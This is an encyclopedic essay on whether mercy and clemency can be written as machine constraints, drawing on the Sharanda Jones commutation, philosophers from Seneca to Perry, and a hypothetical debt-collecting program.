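# Can mercy and clemency be specified as machine constraints?

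## What mercy, clemency and machine constraints are

Mercy is leniency meant to benefit a person who is in one's power. A creditor who lets a ruined debtor off may be showing mercy, as may a soldier who spares a beaten enemy. Mercy shown by a public authority, mainly by pardoning an offence or shortening a sentence, is usually called clemency. Philosophers and lawyers commonly say the giver is free to withhold either. A machine constraint is a condition, set before a system goes into use, that the system's actions must satisfy whatever its goal. Whether mercy can be such a constraint depends on how much of it remains when someone writes it down in advance.

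### The case of Sharanda Jones

In August 1999 a federal jury in Dallas acquitted Sharanda Jones, a restaurant owner, of six drug charges and convicted her of a seventh, conspiracy to distribute crack cocaine. It was her first offence, it involved no violence, and investigators never found any drugs. *How a first crack cocaine offense led to a life sentence* (2015), a Washington Post report carried by the Valdosta Daily Times, explains how her sentence was calculated. Relying on the testimony of co-conspirators, Judge Jorge Solis held Jones responsible for 30 kilograms of powder cocaine and found that she knew or should have known that it would become crack. A government formula converted the powder into 13.39 kilograms of crack, and another 10.528 kilograms, which prosecutors linked to her brother, brought the total to 23.92. Her licence to carry a concealed weapon made the sentence heavier,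 as did her testimony, which prosecutors called false, and her supposed role as an organiser. Jones, who was 32, received a final score of 46, for which the federal sentencing guidelines allowed only life imprisonment, and the federal system had no parole.

Ronald Weich, a former special counsel to the commission that writes the guidelines, told the Post that such laws made judges "look at their calculators instead of into the eyes of the defendants". The remark fairly describes a rule that takes in listed facts and returns a result, even without a computer.

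On 18 December 2015, President Barack Obama shortened the sentences of 95 federal prisoners, including Jones. The White House's *President Obama Grants Commutations and Pardons* (2015) lists 16 April 2016 as the new end date of her prison term.

### Mercy and similar notions

Later writers on mercy return to a definition from Seneca, the Roman Stoic who wrote a treatise on clemency for the young emperor Nero. Seneca gives several definitions, because he thinks a single one might miss part of the subject. He describes mercy as restraint in someone who has the power to take revenge, as a powerful man's gentleness in setting a weaker man's punishment, and as a tendency towards mildness in punishing. The definition he thinks nearest the truth is that mercy remits part of a punishment that is deserved and due. He considers the objection that no virtue gives people less than their due, and replies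 that everyone understands mercy to be something that "stops short of what could deservedly be imposed", in the translation used by the legal philosopher John Tasioulas in *Mercy* (2003).

The word "could" in this definition allows two readings. Tasioulas takes the definition to mean that mercy gives less than justice demands, which raises the old puzzle of how a merciful person can also be just. A later chapter of the treatise, in the English text of Standard Ebooks' *On Clemency*, supports a different reading. There Seneca contrasts mercy with pardon, which he defines as remitting a punishment that one ought to inflict. The wise man never pardons, because he does everything he ought to do. He may still let someone off because of youth, or because the person acted while deceived or drunk, and he does so believing that leniency is the most just course. In showing this kind of mercy, he decides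 "not under any statute, but according to equity and goodness". On this reading, mercy means choosing the low end of what justice allows. Seneca thought the quarrel over pardon was mostly about words.

Applying the definition to Jones raises the awkward question of whether she could ever have deserved a life sentence. Obama thought not. *Mercy*, by the Oxford legal scholar Adam Perry, quotes Obama's explanation for such grants: "The punishment didn't fit the crime". That explanation appeals to equity, which corrects a general rule in a case where applying it would be unjust. Aristotle called this *epieikeia*. Tasioulas distinguishes equity from mercy because mercy tempers even a verdict of justice that already accounts for every particular of the case. If 16 years was the right sentence for Jones, then cutting her term to about 16 years gave her what she was owed.

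Perry resists the conclusion that it was therefore not mercy. English kings in the fourteenth century granted most of their homicide pardons because of circumstances that bore on the offender's blame. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, as the death penalty came to cover more than 300 offences, the Crown used the same power to spare people for whom death was too severe. Contemporaries still called these pardons acts of grace. This evidence about usage supports the modest claim that one act can be both equitable and merciful. The considerations still differ, since equity concerns what the rule should have produced in the case and mercy concerns what the offender can be spared.

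Mitigation is closer to equity than to mercy. A mitigating fact, such as a minor role in the crime, lowers the sentence an offender should receive in the first place, and courts routinely take it into account. Perry imagines a judge who was free to give Jones anything from 16 years to life, weighed everything relevant, and chose 16 years. He says this judge would have acted justly, not mercifully. He follows the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who held that a judge who ignores individual circumstances lacks a sense of justice, and that this failing has nothing to do with mercy.

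Leniency is a broader category than any of these. Prosecutors gave the three witnesses against Jones, one of whom had been her supplier, shorter sentences in exchange for their testimony. They received seven, eight and nineteen and a half years. Tasioulas lists other cases from the history of punishment in which wrongdoers were treated leniently to save the cost of a trial, relieve crowded prisons or find labour for distant colonies. Some of these purposes may be defensible, but the wrongdoer's own plight is incidental to all of them.

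Forgiveness, by contrast, is a change of attitude, usually in the person who suffered the wrong, who gives up resentment. A victim can forgive and still want the punishment carried out, and an official can cut a sentence without forgiving anybody. The Justice Department's *Pardon Attorney* (2018), the guidance for officials who handle clemency petitions, makes the separation explicit: a commutation, which is what Jones received, "does not imply forgiveness of the underlying offense". It shortens the punishment and leaves the conviction standing. A full pardon goes further. As the National Constitution Center summarises American law, it relieves a person of wrongdoing and restores lost civil rights, and the Justice Department's guidance accordingly expects people who ask for one to want forgiveness and not vindication. (Perry uses "pardon" for both, calling Jones's commutation a partial pardon.)

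Amnesty does for a group what pardon does for one person, often before any trial. President Jimmy Carter's proclamation of 21 January 1977 is a borderline example. It pardoned everyone who had committed a non-violent violation of the draft law between 4 August 1964 and 28 March 1973, except employees of the draft system. Anyone who fitted that description was pardoned immediately, and the Justice Department only had to check the facts for those who applied for a certificate. This was legally a pardon, but it worked by description, as an amnesty does, and a clerk or a simple program could have applied most of it.

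### Two orders of discretion

Carter's proclamation left little for anybody to decide afterwards, whereas Obama decided about Jones by name. Perry usefully distinguishes two kinds of discretion. A decider has first-order discretion over an act when they may choose whether to do it, and second-order discretion when they may choose whether to consider some of the reasons for or against it.

He gives the example of an official who issues liquor licences. If the law requires a licence whenever certain conditions hold, the official may need good judgement to tell whether they hold, but has no discretion. If the law instead lists factors and leaves the result open, the official has first-order discretion, but only over the outcome, because the official must consider every factor on the list and no others. If the law also lets the official choose the factors, the official has both first-order and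 second-order discretion.

A sentencing judge normally has to work from a list of required factors. Under the U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence*, a federal court "shall consider" the nature of the offence, the history and characteristics of the defendant, and the purposes of the sentence, including just punishment and deterrence. A judge who fails to consider a required factor, or who sentences on a whim, makes a legal error that a higher court can correct.

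Perry writes that the judge in Jones's case had some discretion of this kind. That conflicts with the Post's account of the hearing, in which the judge, Solis, called the life sentence mandatory. Federal judges gained much wider latitude only after a Supreme Court decision in 2005. In 1999 Solis was closer to the licensing official who only has to check conditions. He used a good deal of judgement in finding that Jones was responsible for 30 kilograms of cocaine, but once he had made his findings, he had no further choice about the sentence.

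The president has both orders of discretion. American Heritage quotes the constitutional historian Edward Corwin as saying that a president may pardon "for good reasons, bad reasons, or no reason at all". Perry cites a federal appeals court, which said that a state governor with a similar power may agonise over every petition or "glance at one or all such petitions and toss them away". Perry limits his claim to the United States because legislatures and courts constrain pardons in some other countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Clemency* (1993) describes the written rules on clemency as advisory. They give petitioners no enforceable rights and do not restrict the president.

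What this means for a petitioner is plain from the two years before Jones's release. In April 2014 the government invited petitions from prisoners who met six criteria. According to the Justice Department's *Obama Administration Clemency Initiative*, these were:

- a sentence that would probably be substantially lower today
- a low-level, non-violent offence without significant ties to organised crime
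- at least ten years served
- no significant criminal history
- good conduct in prison
- no history of violence

Jones, whose lawyer had already filed a petition in 2013, appeared to qualify. Obama granted clemency to 22 prisoners in March 2015 and to 46 more in July, but she was in neither group. No one had to tell her why, and she could not appeal to a court. The Justice Department's *Announcing New Clemency Initiative* gave priority to prisoners who met "all" of the criteria, but the department later wrote "most, if not all". Officials used the criteria to sort thousands of petitions, and Obama could still deny clemency to prisoners who met them or grant it to prisoners who did not.

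### What a machine constraint is

The merciful creditor is a common example in this literature, and a machine version would be a program that collects debts for a lender. Its goal is to recover as much money as possible. A constraint might be that it must never pursue a debtor when doing so would cause more than a set amount of hardship.

A goal ranks the available actions from better to worse, while a constraint removes some of them before the ranking begins. Suppose each action recovers an amount of money *R* and causes hardship *H*, measured on some agreed scale. A designer who wants leniency could put it into the goal by having the program maximise *R* − *λH*, where *λ* is the price in dollars of one unit of hardship. The designer could instead make leniency a constraint by having the program maximise *R* only among actions for which *H* is at most 5.

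Suppose pressing a debtor now would recover $900 and cause 10 units of hardship, while waiting would recover $600 and cause 2. With *λ* at 50, pressing scores 400 and waiting scores 500, so the program waits. If the debt is larger, and pressing would recover $2,000 while waiting would still recover $600, pressing scores 1,500, so the program presses. Under the constraint, the program may not press the debtor, however large the debt.

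A learned disposition differs from a constraint. Developers can train a program on thousands of letters from patient, lenient collectors until it tends to write such letters itself, without anyone stating a condition that its actions must meet. Observers learn what the tendency is by watching the program, and the tendency may fail in a case unlike any in the training examples. Developers can also write a rule in plain words and train a system to follow it. The text is a rule, but the system has acquired a tendency to comply, and a guarantee would need another mechanism, such as separate code that blocks forbidden actions.

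Constraints use three notions studied in deontic logic: obligation, prohibition and permission. Any one of them can be used to define the other two. If *P* means "it is permissible that", an act *x* is obligatory when it is not permissible to omit it, written ¬*P*(¬*x*), and prohibited when it is not permissible to do it, written ¬*P*(*x*). The collection program might be obliged to cancel the debts of people who are dying, prohibited from adding interest while a debtor is in hospital, and permitted to grant extra time to anyone who asks.

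An obligatory act is also permitted, so permission alone doesn't make mercy optional. When people call mercy optional, they mean that the giver may show it and may also refuse it, *P*(*x*) and *P*(¬*x*) together, which is first-order discretion in Perry's sense. This is troublesome for a machine because a two-sided permission, unlike an obligation or a prohibition, doesn't determine what the program does even when it can recognise the situation. If the program may grant extra time and its only goal is money, it will grant the time exactly when that is profitable. Something else has to make it choose leniency, whether a different goal, a learned disposition or a coin toss, and it is far from obvious that any of these amounts to the freedom people have in mind when they call mercy free.

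### Three questions in one

Whether mercy can be specified as a machine constraint is really three questions. One is whether the lenient outcome can be specified. For clemency this is often easy. Dozens of entries in the White House clemency list from December 2015 consist of the same wording and the same date, 16 April 2016.

Another question is whether the reasons for leniency can be specified. A program can read from a file that someone has served ten years, but good conduct and "significant" ties to a gang call for judgement. The Justice Department's traditional grounds for commutation include undue severity, critical illness and old age, but its guidance adds "other equitable factors", which leaves the list open. The list also includes service to the government, such as help to prosecutors, which Tasioulas would not count as a ground for mercy. A designer who copied the official list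 would therefore be specifying leniency in general rather than mercy.

The remaining question is whether an act that follows such a specification would still be mercy. For Tasioulas, the grounds for mercy are features that can recur from case to case, such as sincere repentance or a severely deprived upbringing, so a rule might capture them. He is answering the philosopher Ross Harrison, who held that if mercy is anything, it is the liberty to spare one offender and refuse another whose case is identical. No rule that treats like cases alike could preserve that liberty. Clear examples are unlikely to settle the matter, because cases that some people regard as paradigms of mercy strike others as plainly not mercy at all, as Markosian (2013) observes in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*. Carter's proclamation could easily divide people in this way. It specified an outcome and the facts that triggered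 it, and it spared a great many people, but one can still doubt that the official who later checked an applicant's dates was showing mercy to anyone.

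## Whether mercy can be owed or is always a gift

If people sometimes owe mercy, a designer can at least try to list the facts that require it. But if mercy is always a gift, no facts can require it, and leniency forced by a system's constraints is not mercy. Philosophers usually reach this question through an older one about whether a just person can be merciful.

### The paradox of mercy

The puzzle dates from the eleventh century, when the theologian Anselm asked in *Proslogion* how a supremely just God can give everlasting life to people who merit eternal death. He answered that punishing the wicked is just because it fits what they deserve, and that sparing them is also just because it fits God's goodness. But in a passage that Tasioulas quotes, he admitted that no reason can explain why God saves some people and damns others who are equally wicked.

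Murphy (1986), in *Mercy and Legal Justice*, took the puzzle from God to the criminal courts. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mercy tempers justice, so a merciful judge sometimes departs from what justice requires.
2. To depart from what justice requires is to do an injustice.
3. A disposition to do injustice is a vice.
4. Mercy is therefore a vice, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality".

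Murphy also rejects the defense that the judge had a good reason for leniency, because justice already requires judges to consider every morally relevant difference between offenders. If the facts that moved the judge were relevant, taking them into account was just, and mercy added nothing. If they were irrelevant, the judge should have ignored them. Murphy concludes that a judge in a criminal court should ask only what justice requires.

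One critic suggested that some merciful acts might be neither just nor unjust. Murphy replied that standard retributive theories, on which the state should punish wrongdoers as they deserve, rule this out because they count giving less than the deserved punishment as an injustice. He allows a head of state more latitude, since a president's job may include promoting the good of the whole community. A president might then pardon someone for the community's sake, whatever that person deserves. But such a pardon is leniency, and it need not be a response to the prisoner's own plight.

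### Replies to the paradox

Anyone who wants to keep mercy as a virtue has to reject one of the premises. The first premise fails for a creditor. A lender who lets off a poor debtor had a right to collect the money but no duty to, so letting the debtor off doesn't depart from what justice required. Murphy accepts this kind of mercy. It also fits the idea of a gift well, since the lender gives up something that belonged to him. Tasioulas points out that the model doesn't apply to sentencing, because a judge has a duty to punish and no claim of his own to waive.

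Even a creditor may owe mercy. Markosian mentions the widely held view that Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, is morally obliged to forgo the pound of flesh that his bond allows him to take from Antonio. If that is right, a person can have a legal right to be harsh but a moral duty to be merciful.

The philosopher H. Scott Hestevold tries to show that a judge in a criminal case can have a creditor's freedom. He supposes that one offence can deserve any of several penalties, and that the merciful judge chooses a mild one. This is close to the reading of Seneca on which mercy means choosing a penalty at the low end of what justice allows. Tasioulas objects that mercy sometimes calls for no punishment at all. To cover those cases, the range of deserved penalties would have to run from the maximum to nothing for practically every crime, and a theory of desert with so wide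 a range would give judges no guidance.

In *Mercy*, Alwynne Smart (1968) describes a motorist, sober and driving at a safe speed, who fails to slow down for a pedestrian crossing and kills a child. Two years might be a fair sentence, but her imaginary legal code sets a minimum of ten, so the judge has to recommend mercy. Smart says this judge is only correcting a crude law, and that a judge who refused would be unjust rather than merely strict. She thinks most acts that people call mercy are corrections of this kind and are misnamed.

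For Smart, genuine mercy means imposing less than the penalty that everyone agrees is just, all things considered. She concludes that a judge may do this only when other obligations compel it. If a $500 fine is just and would teach the offender a lesson, but his wife is an invalid and his children are often ill, the judge may be obliged to halve the fine for their sake.

This reverses the usual picture by making genuine mercy always obligatory for a judge. But the reason for leniency now lies with the offender's family. Tasioulas regards this as the main flaw in Smart's account, since mercy is a form of charity towards the wrongdoer. Smart replies that it would be odd to speak of showing mercy to people who have committed no offence. That is a fair point about the family, but the judge still didn't set out to help the offender, so the halved fine is justified leniency rather than mercy.

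Tasioulas accepts that justice and mercy can conflict, but he argues that they are separate values and that a judge who departs from one for the sake of the other need not be acting wrongly. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that calling an act unjust or cruel already means that, all things considered, nobody should do it. Tasioulas objects that when justice and mercy conflict, the just penalty is to some degree cruel, so "unjust" and "cruel" cannot both carry that meaning.

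Tasioulas also rejects Murphy's argument that mercy is redundant. The argument, he says, works only if "justice" covers every morally relevant consideration, and anyone who uses the word that broadly has assumed the conclusion. Judges should attend to relevant facts because they are relevant, whatever we call them. This seems right, but it shows only that mercy could be a separate value. Tasioulas accepts that he still has to say which facts make mercy relevant.

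### Grounds for mercy

His answer depends on a communicative theory of punishment, on which the point of punishing is to convey society's condemnation to the offender, in the hope that he will accept it, repent and make amends. The seriousness of the crime fixes how much punishment would express the right degree of condemnation. That amount may still be an excessive hardship for a particular person. Tasioulas takes four grounds for mercy from legal practice:

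- a severely deprived upbringing, which made it hard for the offender to form a decent character
- circumstances around the crime that made it unusually hard to obey the law
- a grave misfortune, such as a life-threatening illness, which the full punishment would make cruelly worse
- sincere repentance, shown by a reformed character and amends to the victims

He illustrates misfortune by imagining a father who breaks the law by failing to fit smoke detectors and then loses his entire family in a fire. The loss does not make the father's offence less serious, but the point of punishing him would be to make him attend to what he did, and he is already consumed by it.

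In the philosophy master's thesis *Uncompromising Mercy*, Bell (2008) replies that leniency here is plain justice. If the father deserves a certain amount of suffering and has already suffered far more, a judge who adds nothing gives him no less than he deserves. Smart says something similar about a driver who runs over his own child. This reply works only if grief and punishment are amounts of the same thing, so that one can count toward the other. In *The Intrusion of Mercy*, Antony Duff (2007), who also holds a communicative theory, finds it hard to see how such a loss could serve the purpose of punishment. Bell's reply therefore has little force on a communicative theory, although it would be a good one if punishment were simply a quantity of pain.

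### The abused woman who kills

Circumstances around the crime are a harder case, because they seem to bear on how guilty the offender is. Tasioulas cites *Duffy*, an English case of 1949. A woman killed her husband, who had been violent towards her, after they quarrelled and he went to bed. The courts rejected her plea of provocation because she had not suddenly and temporarily lost her self-control, and her murder conviction stood. The jury recommended mercy. The authorities changed her death sentence to life imprisonment, and she served less than three years.

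Tasioulas then considers a woman in a similar position, who kills her partner in his sleep after years of abuse, and distinguishes four things a court might say about her.

A woman who kills after suffering abuse may have been made mentally ill by it, so that she was not fully accountable for what she did. English law calls this diminished responsibility. Or she may have been of sound mind but had such good reason for fear or anger that she has an excuse, as in the defences of duress and provocation. If neither applies, her history can still mitigate the crime, because killing to escape an intolerable situation is less blameworthy than killing for money.

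The court considers mercy only after it has settled all of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a killing for money deserves 20 years, and that mitigation reduces what she deserves to 8. The court can then consider her as a basically decent person who is about to be punished for failing a test that nobody should have had to face. If compassion for her in that position leads the court to impose 2 years, the further reduction of 6 years is mercy.

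Bell thinks the second reduction is the same kind as the first. Severe obstacles show that the woman's will was less malicious than it seemed, and someone with a less malicious will deserves less punishment. On this view she deserved 2 years all along, and the court could have reached that figure in one step instead of two.

Tasioulas argues against this without relying on invented numbers. People sometimes believe that a culpable wrongdoer should receive almost no punishment. But a deliberate killing without justification or excuse is always serious enough that mitigation alone cannot reduce the deserved sentence to almost nothing. People must therefore have some other reason for their belief, and it is plainly the offender's plight rather than, say, the cost of prisons. Bell could answer that the belief itself shows the offender to be less guilty than the law supposes, and it is hard to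 see what evidence would settle the matter.

Keeping the two steps apart has a practical advantage. Without a separate idea of mercy, a sympathetic court has to call the woman mentally abnormal, which may be false and demeaning, or stretch the law of excuses to cover her. Tasioulas's approach lets the court hold her fully responsible and still spare her. He admits that mitigation and mercy have no sharp boundary, and that legal doctrine has to draw a line where moral reasoning doesn't provide a clear one.

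### Gifts, duties and like cases

If mercy has grounds, it matters more whether a judge who sees that they are present must act on them or is merely allowed to.

In *On Mercy* (1972), the philosopher Claudia Card thought it "difficult to recognize an action as the showing of mercy" if the agent was obliged to do it. She still thought an offender can deserve mercy. In a principle Murphy quotes, she says mercy "ought to be shown" when two things would be true without it. The offender's unusual misfortunes would make him suffer more, over his life as a whole, than his basic character deserves, and he would be worse off in this respect than the people who stand to benefit from punishing him. But Card says that deserving mercy creates no obligation to show it.

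Murphy doesn't see how she can say both. Part of her view is easy enough to defend, since people often deserve things that nobody has a duty to give them. For example, the runner who trained hardest may deserve to win, but the other runners have no duty to slow down. It is harder to explain how people can be under no obligation to show mercy and yet ought to show it, unless "ought" means only that showing it would be good.

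Official usage doesn't clearly favour Card. *Mercy and Criminal Justice* (1992), which defends merciful sentencing against Murphy, cites a 1956 Canadian government report on two kinds of pardon. The report describes both as acts of grace, but says the recipient of one kind is "morally entitled" to it, while the other is "a pure act of grace". The article connects the first kind with innocence. The report evidently allows that grace can be owed, although freeing an innocent person is not what most philosophers mean by mercy.

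Markosian offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that an act is merciful only if the harsher alternative was also permissible, but that the relevant kind of permission varies with context. Suppose the law allows a sentence of five to ten years for a theft, and a judge moved by compassion gives five. Lawyers discussing the case have legal permission in mind, so they can truly call the sentence merciful even if ten years would have been morally wrong. In a discussion of the judge's moral character, the same sentence might not count as mercy. Markosian admits that he has no complete theory of how context determines which kind of permission is relevant. Still, his analysis explains how a judge can be legally free to refuse mercy and morally bound to give it.

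The objection from equal treatment is more damaging to the idea of mercy as a gift. Ross Harrison holds that mercy is the liberty to treat identical cases differently, and he concludes that the state should not have it. Private individuals bear the risks of their own merciful impulses. But a state's decisions affect its citizens' interests, so the state has to justify them by their content, not merely by the official's freedom to make them.

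Smart reaches a similar result by supposing that a state tries to be fair with its gifts of mercy. If a judge lets one offender off lightly, every identical offender should get the same treatment, now and in later years. Eventually everyone regards the lighter penalty as the just one, and the state lowers the penalties for other crimes to keep them in proportion. Then a judge shows mercy again, and the process repeats until nobody is punished.

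The slide depends on leniency that has no reason behind it. If a judge spares an offender because he is dying, fairness requires the same treatment only for other offenders who are dying. Tasioulas makes a related point against Harrison, arguing that if mercy is leniency without reasons, it is mysterious why anyone should value it. Since grounds for mercy can recur, a judge who acts on them can treat like cases alike.

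Tasioulas then argues that a judge normally has a duty to act on these grounds when nothing outweighs them. The judge already has a duty to impose the just sentence, and Tasioulas thinks only a duty of mercy would be weighty enough to justify departing from it, since duties are especially stringent reasons that people may not set aside at will. The argument applies to officials who have a prior duty to punish. A creditor has no duty to collect, so the argument doesn't rule out that a creditor's mercy is a gift.

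Some philosophers would call mercy an imperfect duty, one that leaves a person free to choose when to fulfil it. People have that latitude with charity because anyone who helped every needy person would soon be needy too. Tasioulas replies that judges do not face this problem and can show mercy wherever the grounds for it prevail.

Bell grants that Tasioulas has shown how a judge could be merciful without undermining the law, but thinks he hasn't shown why sympathy for an offender should oblige anyone to show mercy. Her own answer begins with David Woods, who stabbed a 77-year-old man to death during a robbery in 1984 and whom Indiana executed in 2007. Woods's mother had neglected and abused him, and when he was fourteen the state took him away and moved him through a series of inadequate foster homes. Bell argues that a state is liable to the victims of child abuse, and therefore generally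 ought to show them mercy if they later commit crimes. Liability is a clearer source of the duty than compassion, but it covers fewer people, since a terminally ill man who had a happy childhood would have no such claim.

Tasioulas thinks offenders have, at most, a right to present a case for mercy. A judge who shows mercy has to guess whether the offender has really reformed and whether his childhood was as dreadful as he says. The judge and the community may be obliged to take that gamble, but Tasioulas thinks it goes too far to say that the offender has a right to have them take it.

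Tasioulas's position still allows some unequal treatment. In some cases neither justice nor mercy outweighs the other, and a judge may properly follow either. One offender may then serve a longer sentence than another only because his judge was less compassionate. Tasioulas suggests that legal rules could settle such cases, though some judges would then have to act against their own moral character.

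### Whether mercy belongs inside the law

Duff agrees with much of this. He thinks that mercy responds to reasons, that an offender's suffering might demand it, and that it treats like cases alike by its own standards. If two men committed the same crime and one has since fallen gravely ill, the healthy man can't complain when the sick man receives mercy, but a second sick man could complain if he were refused it. But Duff thinks these reasons come from outside the criminal law, and that a judge who acts on them steps beyond the role of a judge.

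Duff gives the example of a friend who has betrayed his trust. He goes to the friend's house to confront him and learns at the door that the friend's wife has just died. It would be grotesque to continue. The friend deserves the criticism as much as before, but nobody should now expect him to attend to it. A judge may be in a similar position when an offender has just lost his wife. As a judge, she should impose the sentence that the crime deserves, but she is also a fellow citizen and a human being, and sometimes she ought to act as one.

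Duff keeps mercy outside the law to protect privacy. A liberal state should judge what people do without prying into their character. If the law listed a bad upbringing as a ground for leniency, courts would have to pry into defendants' lives. A judge may still find a defendant's history too tragic to ignore, although Duff is unsure whether upbringing is ever a good enough reason for mercy. In his view, the law cannot provide for such mercy because a judge who grants it goes beyond the law's normal limits.

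This works better for some grounds than for others. A court pries when it asks whether someone's childhood damaged his character, but hardly at all when it reads a death certificate or a medical diagnosis. Public authorities, such as the Justice Department in its guidance on commutation, also list such grounds without obvious harm. Tasioulas's limited right gives him a further reply to Duff, because an offender who presents a case for mercy chooses what to reveal.

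The case law gives Duff some support. In *Bernard*, which Tasioulas quotes in a footnote, the English Court of Appeal said that a serious medical condition may justify a lighter sentence "as an act of mercy" and not "by virtue of a general principle".

Tasioulas and Duff disagree about whether repentance is a reason to reduce punishment. Tasioulas thinks full punishment is in some way excessive for a person who has already repented. For Duff, punishment is also the offender's public apology to fellow citizens, most of whom don't know him and can't judge his sincerity. Someone who has truly repented will want to make that apology in full, so his repentance is no reason to shorten it. Duff concedes that this sounds harsh given the prison terms British and American courts impose, but says it would sound less harsh under the milder punishments he favours.

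### Conditions a program could check

The creditor's case is the simplest to program. A lender can have its debt-collecting software cancel debts on any conditions it likes, because the claims are the lender's to waive. The conditions can be few and need not capture what every debtor deserves. A borrower who doesn't meet them suffers no injustice, unless he was owed mercy for some other reason. A program that helps a court or a benefits office is different, because the state can't give away justice the way a lender gives away money.

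On Murphy's view, a list of relevant facts in a sentencing program belongs to the rules of justice. A program that reduced the sentence for provocation would be applying a better rule than one that didn't, but this would not be mercy. Smart would say the same of most such lists. The cases she counts as genuine mercy depend instead on facts about the offender's dependants, such as an invalid wife or a sick child, which a program could often find in a file.

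Smart also argues that a strict utilitarian can never show mercy. Someone who always imposes whichever penalty does the most good has no separate idea of a just penalty, and so has nothing to reduce. A debt-collecting program that only counts hardship as a negative in its score can't show mercy either. When it gives a debtor more time, it is choosing the highest-scoring action and forgoes nothing. Smart's argument gives a designer a reason to represent the claim separately from the constraint that tempers its collection.

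On Card's view, a program might report that an offender deserves mercy, but only someone free to refuse mercy could grant it. Even the report would be difficult to produce, because her conditions require comparing a person's suffering over a whole life with the quality of his character. On Harrison's view, any list that treats like cases alike excludes mercy. A program could restore the liberty he describes by drawing lots among identical offenders, but this would treat them differently without justification, which he thinks a state must not do.

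Tasioulas and Bell both think that facts about the offender can make mercy obligatory. Bell's ground is probably easier to document, since the state keeps records of the children it takes into care, though those records would miss abuse that no official noticed. Tasioulas's grounds include illness, which a doctor can certify, and a violent marriage, which witnesses can describe. The duty arises when nothing outweighs the ground, so a program would also have to weigh the ground against the gravity of the crime. *Mercy and Criminal Justice* describes judges as bound by competing principles that nobody has yet put in a fixed order. A designer who wrote such an order would be deciding something that courts have left open.

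A program with a closed list can't respond to an offender whose misfortune its designers did not foresee. To respect the right to present a case for mercy, the system would also need a way for people to raise facts outside the list, and someone or something able to judge them. Duff would give the list even less authority. It might alert a judge that a defendant is dying or bereaved, but only a person with other roles besides applying the law could decide to set it aside.

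Repentance is the hardest condition to check, because offenders have a strong incentive to fake it. Tasioulas quotes Montaigne, the French essayist, who found no quality "so easy to counterfeit as devotion" unless a person's whole life conforms to it. A program can't observe remorse, but it can record an apology, a completed course or a payment to the victim. Once offenders know which of these count, the insincere can supply them as readily as the sincere. Tasioulas also thinks there are limits to how far a state may use its power to look into people's souls, so collecting more data would not fully solve the problem. A merciful judge accepts the risk of being deceived, partly out of hope that people can change. With a program, whoever decides what counts as repentance accepts that risk in advance, for offenders they will never meet.

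## Whether a programmed act can be an act of mercy

A debt-collecting program that must give sick debtors more time makes their lives easier, but it isn't obvious that anybody has shown them mercy. To decide, we need a definition of a merciful act, and Perry gives an unusually exact one in an early draft of his article. The much-revised version published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2018 may have different conditions.

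### Perry's definition

Philosophers broadly agree that an account of mercy begins with a giver who has a choice between a harsher and a milder act, takes the milder one, and is in some sense unconstrained. The milder act must actually do less harm, not just appear to. If a Mafia informer is safe only in prison, a president who releases him to his former associates has not been merciful.

Murphy and Perry disagree about what "unconstrained" means. Murphy takes it to mean that the giver has a right, as a matter of justice, to be harsh. Perry answers with a pirate who is about to make a captive walk the plank and then relents. Justice, law and morality all forbade the killing, yet the pirate may still have shown mercy, so mercy can't depend on having permission to be harsh. Perry looks instead to the phrase "at someone's mercy", which describes being subject to another person's whims. The captive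 is at the pirate's mercy whatever the pirate is permitted to do. A debtor who can blackmail his creditor, or charm him into anything, is not at the creditor's mercy, even if the creditor has every right to collect.

To make this precise, Perry borrows from republican political philosophers, for whom freedom means not living under anyone's arbitrary power. In Frank Lovett's version, power is arbitrary unless its holder faces constraints that are both external and effective. An external constraint is backed by third parties and doesn't depend only on the holder's own judgement or psychology. An effective constraint makes the holder fairly likely to comply. Appeal courts constrain a sentencing judge in this way. A health inspector also has rules to apply, but if nobody checks whether he overlooks violations, restaurant owners are at his mercy. He may let a struggling owner off, or he may ask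 for a bribe.

Unchecked power and a lenient outcome are still not enough for mercy. A duellist with his sword at his opponent's throat might remember that he left the iron on at home and run off. His opponent would then survive by luck. Perry therefore requires an intention to spare the recipient harm, an idea he takes from the philosopher Andrew Brien.

Perry does not require compassion for an act to count as mercy. After the siege of Calais, which began in 1346, Edward III ordered the execution of six leading citizens. He cared nothing for the men and spared them only to please Queen Philippa, who had begged him to relent. In 2011 Ameneh Bahrami, an Iranian woman whom a rejected suitor had blinded with acid, gave up her legal right to have him blinded in return. One reason she gave was that the world was watching the case. Perry counts both acts as mercy because Edward and Bahrami intended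 to spare the recipients, whatever their further motives.

The last step uses the example of a parent whose grown son steals from the family and keeps coming back for help. The parent has never refused him and doesn't refuse him now. Perry calls this love, not mercy, because the outcome was never in doubt. A second example shows that the order of events matters. Cooking for a friend with a broken leg isn't mercy if you had already planned to do it when you heard that he had insulted you. It is mercy if you hear of the insult first, don't want to help him, and then overcome your anger.

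In full, one person is merciful to another when:

- the giver can choose between two acts, one of which would spare the recipient more harm
- no external and effective constraint governs that choice
- the giver was at first mainly motivated to do the harsher act
- the giver then had a change of mind
- the giver does the milder act, intending to spare the recipient harm

Requiring a change of mind rules out more seemingly merciful acts than any of the other conditions. A spiteful creditor who relents could be merciful to a ruined man, but a gentle one who never thinks of collecting from him could not. Most pardons also fail this condition. Obama probably had no attitude towards Sharanda Jones before he considered her petition, so he had no harsh intention of his own to give up. He undid a harsh decision that a judge had made. Perry calls this "deconstructed" mercy, because its elements are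 spread across an institution. He also mentions a bolder view, on which the government is a single agent that changed its mind, but he does not rely on it.

### Rival accounts

To explain why mercy is unexpected, the philosopher George Rainbolt proposed in 1990 that a merciful act treats someone less harshly than one would normally expect in the circumstances. Perry objects that Rainbolt never says whose normal behaviour sets the standard, and adds that if most drivers ran people over, a driver who refrained to protect his bumper would not be merciful.

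A program makes the first objection more pressing. Debtors are surprised when a lender's software first waives a late fee, but they expect the waiver once the software has granted it for a year to everyone who qualifies. The waiver is then no longer mercy when compared with the program's own record, though it still is when compared with what other lenders do.

Rainbolt's second account, from 1997, is roughly that a person shows mercy by intentionally not treating someone harshly despite having a fairly strong reason to do so. Perry thinks this wrongly counts the ever-helpful parent as merciful, unless "having" a reason means feeling drawn to act on it. Rainbolt's account is easier for a machine to satisfy than Perry's because it requires neither unchecked power nor a change of mind. If a program passes up $900, which its owner regards as a strong reason for harsh treatment, the dispute would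 be over whether it did so intentionally.

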